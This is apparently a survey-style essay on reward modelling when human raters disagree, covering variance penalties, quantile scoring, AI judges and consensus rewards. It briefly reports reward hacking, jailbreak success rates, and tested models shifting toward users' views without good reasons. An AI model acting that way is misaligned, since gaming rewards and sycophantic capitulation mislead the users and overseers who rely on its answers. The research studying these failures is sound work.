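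In one illustration, eight of the ten reward models in an ensemble score a suspect response highly and two give it a low score. If all ten are estimates of one true reward, the two may have caught a mistake, and caution is sensible. But the scores would look the same if each model represented a tenth of the population, and a variance penalty would then suppress a response that 80% of people like. The penalty formula can't distinguish these cases, so a developer who uses it to stop reward hacking will also suppress contested answers, to the extent that the variance includes disagreement between people.

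Changing the signs gives an optimistic version, β log(average of exp(r/β)), which *A Unifying Lens* derives from a Bayesian argument. It raises the reward of uncertain responses, so the paper doesn't recommend it for preventing reward hacking. When the scores come from groups, training one policy on this reward produces exactly a mixture of the groups' own ideal policies, because the exponentials add. The weights depend on the groups' scores as well as their shares of the population. With β = 1 and equal starting odds, the 60% group in the example gets 87% of the mixture because its scores are higher. Adding a constant to one group's scores would also change the weights.

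### Evidence for cautious scoring

Siththaranjan and colleagues used cautious scoring to defend against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. Scoring by a low quantile (0.01) instead of the mean cut their fixed-score model's jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4%. A standard reward model had a rate of 25.1%. All these models had trained on merged judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

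The low quantile works here because a jailbroken response is both helpful and harmful. Judgements of helpfulness raise its score and judgements of harmlessness lower it, so using the low quantile reduces jailbreaks by giving priority to the harmlessness judgements. A developer would want that in this case. But the rule follows the lowest judgements regardless of which criterion matters more, so it would also avoid long answers if half of the raters hated them.

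Fang and colleagues tested caution on their two-anchor model, which uses extra labels on single responses to fix the scale of the predicted means and standard deviations. They replaced the mean with the quantile

r_q = μ + Φ⁻¹(q) · s

where Φ⁻¹(q) is negative for any q below one half. For the contested answer, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.47, r_q falls below the bland answer's 0.5 once q is under 0.42. In best-of-n selection on 500 prompts, lower quantiles chose better responses according to UltraRM-13b, a larger reward model that served as the "gold" judge.

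The majority-label model and the unanchored mean-and-variance model did about as well in best-of-n selection as a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares, but they soon degraded under the stronger optimization pressure of reinforcement learning. The anchored models remained stable in reinforcement learning, which is evidence more for anchoring than for cautious scoring, because the quantile comparison covered only best-of-n selection.

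The diffusion reward model draws samples from a distribution of scores. Wang and colleagues used it to rank responses more cautiously, by the mean score minus 0.4 standard deviations instead of the mean, but this made little difference.

| Test | Candidates | Mean | Cautious score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with checkable answers | 2 | 51.21 | 51.27 | 0.06 |
| Tasks with checkable answers | 16 | 57.38 | 57.56 | 0.18 |
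| Tasks with checkable answers | 32 | 57.64 | 57.80 | 0.16 |
| Harmlessness | 3 | 62.49 | 62.79 | 0.30 |
| Helpfulness | 3 | 68.23 | 68.61 | 0.38 |

The gain was positive in all nine settings tested but never exceeded 0.38 points. The tasks in the first three rows include mathematics and programming, where the spread in scores can't reflect a difference in values.

Accuracy improved more when Wang and colleagues discarded the 30% of helpfulness and harmlessness decisions about which the model was least certain, rising by between 4.6 and 7.3 points on the rest. The remaining decisions are easier, so this isn't an improvement on the same task, but it does suggest that the predicted spread is more useful for deciding when to ask a person than for adjusting scores. In their reinforcement-learning experiment, they used the plain mean, and the policy scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation,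 against 73.6 and 71.5 for policies trained with two conventional reward models.

A variance penalty is easiest to justify when there is one right answer. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compared an ensemble of five preference models with a synthetic oracle on 37,614 pairs of responses. The average variance between members was 0.0100 where the ensemble disagreed with the oracle and 0.0057 where it agreed. With a single oracle there are no competing values, so the penalty mostly applies to mistakes.

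A related approach applies caution only to harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) controls the whole distribution of a policy's harm costs relative to that of the starting policy. This improved harmlessness compared with methods that control only the average cost, and helpfulness stayed competitive. Because the method keeps harm costs separate from the helpfulness reward, it gives developers no reason to penalise disagreement about length or tone.

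None of these experiments measured whether disagreement was preserved. As in the ensemble experiments, a policy that erased every minority view could still get the best score from a gold reward model. If UltraRM-13b scored the majority's preferred answers higher, suppressing the minority's preferred answers would raise the measured quality. Testing for preservation would require separate scores from people who disagree, such as the 60% and the 40% in the example.

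### AI judges on contested pairs

Many comparisons in this field rely on an AI judge, a language model that reads two responses and picks the better one or marks them as tied. Zhang and colleagues ran a widely used judging prompt on pairs that several people had already compared, and recorded how often the judge picked a winner.

| Type of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 73.1% | 64.6% |
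| Tied | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly contested | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat less decisive on contested pairs overall, but not on strongly contested ones. Like the Bradley-Terry models in the same paper, it could partly detect when responses were similar in quality, but not when they divided people.

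The judge also favored certain types of response. On contested pairs for prompts from Anthropic's harmful-prompt data, when one response complied and the other refused, it preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. When both refused, responses that suggested professional help won 77% of the time, and plain statements of inability to comply won 22%. For underspecified prompts, it scored responses that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for responses that asked what the user meant.

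This puts some reasonable policies at a disadvantage. A developer might want a model to refuse whenever a substantial minority thinks it should, or to ask for clarification when a prompt is ambiguous. On the WildBench prompts that Zhang and colleagues identified as divisive, the benchmark's judge preferred compliance in every case where some responses complied and others refused. Models that asked for clarification lost in five of six cases. A model trained to maximise such verdicts would learn to comply when people disagree about refusing, and to guess what an ambiguous prompt means instead of asking.

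Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. That would stop the unfair penalties, but contested questions would then go untested unless someone built a separate benchmark for them, with several human votes per pair.

### The case for a consensus reward

One argument for a single reward is that some safety rules should hold for every user, whatever the raters prefer. If 5% of people want instructions for a weapon, a model does not become more just by preserving their view and giving them the instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise warn that catering to a subset with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Fixed rules might also override little disagreement. Wang and colleagues found that MultiPref's raters were unanimous on harmlessness for 87% of pairs, while at least two raters took opposite sides on overall preference for 46%. Some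 of that unanimity probably comes from pairs in which neither response was harmful.

Most advocates of preserved disagreement could accept this premise, because it covers only a limited set of requests. A developer can enforce a rule about weapons and still let answers vary in length, tone and emphasis. It is harder to decide where the rules should stop. For example, raters disagreed about a MultiPref pair in which one response listed acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and the other rejected the idea.

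A defender of the consensus reward can also argue that some splits are errors, which nobody should want to preserve. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) give some support for this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons between summaries. The model trained on the pairs with the least agreement learned slowest and was clearly the least accurate. Its scores also had almost no correlation with experts' ratings of relevance (0.09, compared with 0.74 for the best model). Their example of an evenly split pair is two summaries of a question about a road trip. The summaries say nearly the same thing, and 11 people preferred each one. They also cite an earlier summarisation project in which researchers agreed on between 65% and 80% of comparisons, depending on the difficulty, and on about 95% after discussing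 them. Discussion may have corrected mistakes, but it may also have led some people to give way.

However, the most accurate of the four models was trained on pairs with a mixture of agreement levels, and it beat the model trained on the pairs with the most agreement. Dropping contested pairs would have reduced accuracy even when measured against a single consensus. A consensus reward also doesn't remove errors that many raters share. Collecting a second vote from the same rater on the same pair would distinguish raters who waver from raters who consistently disagree, whichever kind of reward the developer then chose.

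A third premise is that rater pools are unrepresentative. If 60% of a developer's contractors prefer an answer, the share among users could be 40%, and a method that reproduces the 60% exactly will be wrong about users. This is a good reason not to treat vote shares as facts about the public, but it's a weak argument for consensus, because a consensus reward comes from the same pool, and near an even split a small bias in the pool can reverse the winner. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% supported equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A pool drawn mostly from either group would show a clear majority for that group's view.

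Chua and colleagues also asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses as acceptable or not, instead of choosing a favourite. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one acceptable response. In one example, 1957 and 1963 are both defensible dates for the country's independence, since Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

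The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural disagreement than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgement were an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-accepted responses by chance. The result does show that forced choices can make an acceptable response look like a bad one. It could even support a consensus reward, because an answer that most people accept is often available.

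Finally, one model is cheaper to run and easier to audit. Eight policies need eight sets of safety tests, and a fault that appears only for certain users is harder to find. This is probably the main practical reason to prefer a single policy, and it applies even if the eight would share most of their parameters. But a single policy could still be trained to present several views. An auditor of a consensus reward also has to find out whose preferences it contains. As Halpern and colleagues point out, fitting one reward to conflicting judgements hides how the trade-offs between them were settled. Training on every vote and training on majority labels apply different voting rules, and the auditor can't tell from the finished model which rule was used.

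### Softening a single reward

Some methods keep one reward but make it less decisive where people disagree. Training on vote shares is the simplest. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose an alternative for datasets with only one vote per pair. They asked a language model, Llama-3 70B, to judge each pair ten times, and turned the results into a margin

m = |votes for A − 5| / 5

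which is 1 if the ten judgements are unanimous, 0.2 if they split 6–4 and 0 if they split evenly. The loss on a pair becomes −log σ(g − m), where g is the reward gap in favour of the response that the human rater chose.

The margin makes training widen the reward gap more strongly for pairs on which raters agree. At a gap of 1, the slope of the loss is −0.50 for a unanimous pair and −0.27 for an evenly split one. The margin doesn't stop the gap on a split pair from growing, because m = 0 gives the ordinary loss for a single vote. A vote-share label would stop the gap at 0.41 for a 60/40 pair.

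To test the method, three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts allow several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the other 44, it hardly changed (0.802 to 0.799). The gain is modest for a test this small, and the correlation fell on two of the six datasets. The ten judgements measure how much one language model's answers vary, which may not match how much people differ. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method still aggregates preferences and doesn't settle how to represent minorities fairly.

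*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues) starts from several human votes. It turns each vote into a low, middle and high estimate of the preference for response A, such as 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for "A is clearly better" or 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for a tie. It then combines the raters' estimates, giving more weight to criteria on which raters agree, and averages the resulting three numbers into one target. Direct preference optimization then trains the policy on this target, much as it would on a vote share.

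The paper's combination step gives a lone dissenter less weight than a plain average would, although the paper describes the step as preserving minority preferences. Suppose that, on a single criterion, three raters say A is clearly better and one says B is. The method ranks raters by how close they are to the consensus, so the dissenter comes last and, with the published settings, gets a weight of about 7%. The target is then about 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a plain average of the middle estimates. The low and high estimates seem to add little, since they lie equally far from the middle one and cancel out in the final average.

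Pan and colleagues report better results than standard direct preference optimization on majority labels. On 200 agreed pairs from MultiPref, accuracy rose from 79.5% to 90.0%. The AUROC for telling 200 contested pairs from the agreed ones rose from 0.75 to 0.81, although the untrained model already scored 0.73. They didn't compare the method with training on plain vote shares, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the more elaborate weighting.

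One measure of success on contested pairs is how close the predicted probability is to 50%. By that measure, a model that correctly predicts a 75/25 split scores worse than one that predicts 50% every time. The measure is useful for checking whether a model is uncertain about contested pairs, but it doesn't test how accurately the model predicts the split among raters.

The trained policy's answers were also more varied. On prompts where raters had disagreed, the entropy of its output was 6.87, compared with 6.66 before training and 5.75 after standard direct preference optimization. The other two measures, which count repeated phrases, also showed more variety. All three measure variety in wording, so the answers could still express one view in many ways.

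### Making disagreement visible to users

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that choosing the right way to combine preferences isn't enough, because a system can match the population's views on average while agreeing with each user in turn. Giving each user the policy that suits them had the highest average score in the earlier table, but it is also the most exposed to this objection.

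They ask for three kinds of behaviour in a conversation. The model should acknowledge the limits of any view it expresses, which they call scoping. It should point out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones (signalling). And it should change its position only because of a new argument or new evidence, not because the user insisted (repair). They think repair is the hardest to train because raters judge single responses and often reward those that give way to the user.

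The evidence comes from a small test of two older models, with 198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o. On contested questions, both tended to move towards the user's view without giving good reasons. It is less certain how strongly ordinary preference data push models in that direction, since raters in the English part of the Community Alignment dataset only slightly favoured responses that agreed with the user.

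The proposal also requires someone to decide which reasons are good, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that their scoring method assumes a particular answer. The proposal suits some disagreements better than others. A user who asks whether a country should abolish inheritance tax may want to know that people disagree and why, but someone asking for a bean recipe doesn't need to know that 40% of raters would have preferred a shorter one.
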